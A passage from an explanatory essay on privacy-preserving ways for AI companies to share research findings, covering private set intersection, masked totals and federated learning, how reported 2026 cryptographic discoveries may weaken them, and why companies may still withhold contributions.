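Other plans are at an earlier stage. *Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of proprietary AI needs to protect both sides, partly because the weights of leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. NIST, the US standards agency, has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects it to inform voluntary standards. Using set intersection to compare AI companies' lists of failed projects seems to be only an idea so far.

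### Whether the 2026 discoveries weaken these tools

Private set intersection may be vulnerable to the cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected systems in their December statement, so outsiders have to infer them from others' responses. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that a well-resourced government may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system. Where newer encryption isn't available, Firefox will prefer a stronger elliptic curve to two common ones, P-256 and Curve25519. The US National Security Agency has told organisations to remove weaker elliptic-curve and Diffie-Hellman options, as iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reported. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thinks the agency's advice points to P-256 and Curve25519, according to Root.cz's *Cloudflare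 varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*, but the agency hasn't confirmed this.

Set intersection uses the same kinds of mathematics. *A Note on Cryptographic Algorithms for Private Data Analysis* (2020) suggests elliptic curves as the more secure way to run it. If a curve turns out to be weak, anyone who took part in an exchange or recorded its unencrypted messages could work out a company's secret exponent and test guesses against its unmatched entries, just as A could with the number 23. Companies whose lists must stay secret for years shouldn't rely on either of the suspect curves.

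A stronger curve may be enough for now. A permanent replacement will take more work than one for ordinary encryption. The new post-quantum key-exchange standard doesn't let two parties apply their secrets in either order, so companies would need a different matching protocol.

Masked totals are safer. If the laboratories exchange truly random masks in person, secrecy does not depend on any unproven mathematics. Laboratories that agree on masks over the internet normally need public-key cryptography, but they can switch to the post-quantum standards, which OpenAI and Anthropic say their discoveries do not affect. The same switch is possible for federated learning with masked updates.

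Anthropic's November papers attack structured lattices, the type of mathematics used in efficient homomorphic encryption schemes. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* that these schemes rely on such lattices, while a much slower scheme is not vulnerable to the attack. The attack is far from practical. Researchers told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that it would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Even so, Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before.

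### Companies still have to contribute

Even perfect secrecy would not give a company a reason to take part. In the earlier example of five companies, if encryption reduced what each company loses by depositing a finding from 3 to 0.5, each would still gain 0.5 by withholding it.

Set intersection gives companies slightly more incentive to contribute, because a company has to enter an idea to learn whether a rival has tried it. But it can enter its new ideas and leave out its own failures. In federated learning, the masks that hide each company's data also make it hard to measure how much the company has added, and Oldenhof and colleagues describe private ways of measuring this as largely unexplored. They argue that a MELLODDY member had little reason to sabotage the shared model, since it wanted a good model for itself. But a member could still have held back its most valuable data and let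 the other nine improve the trunk.
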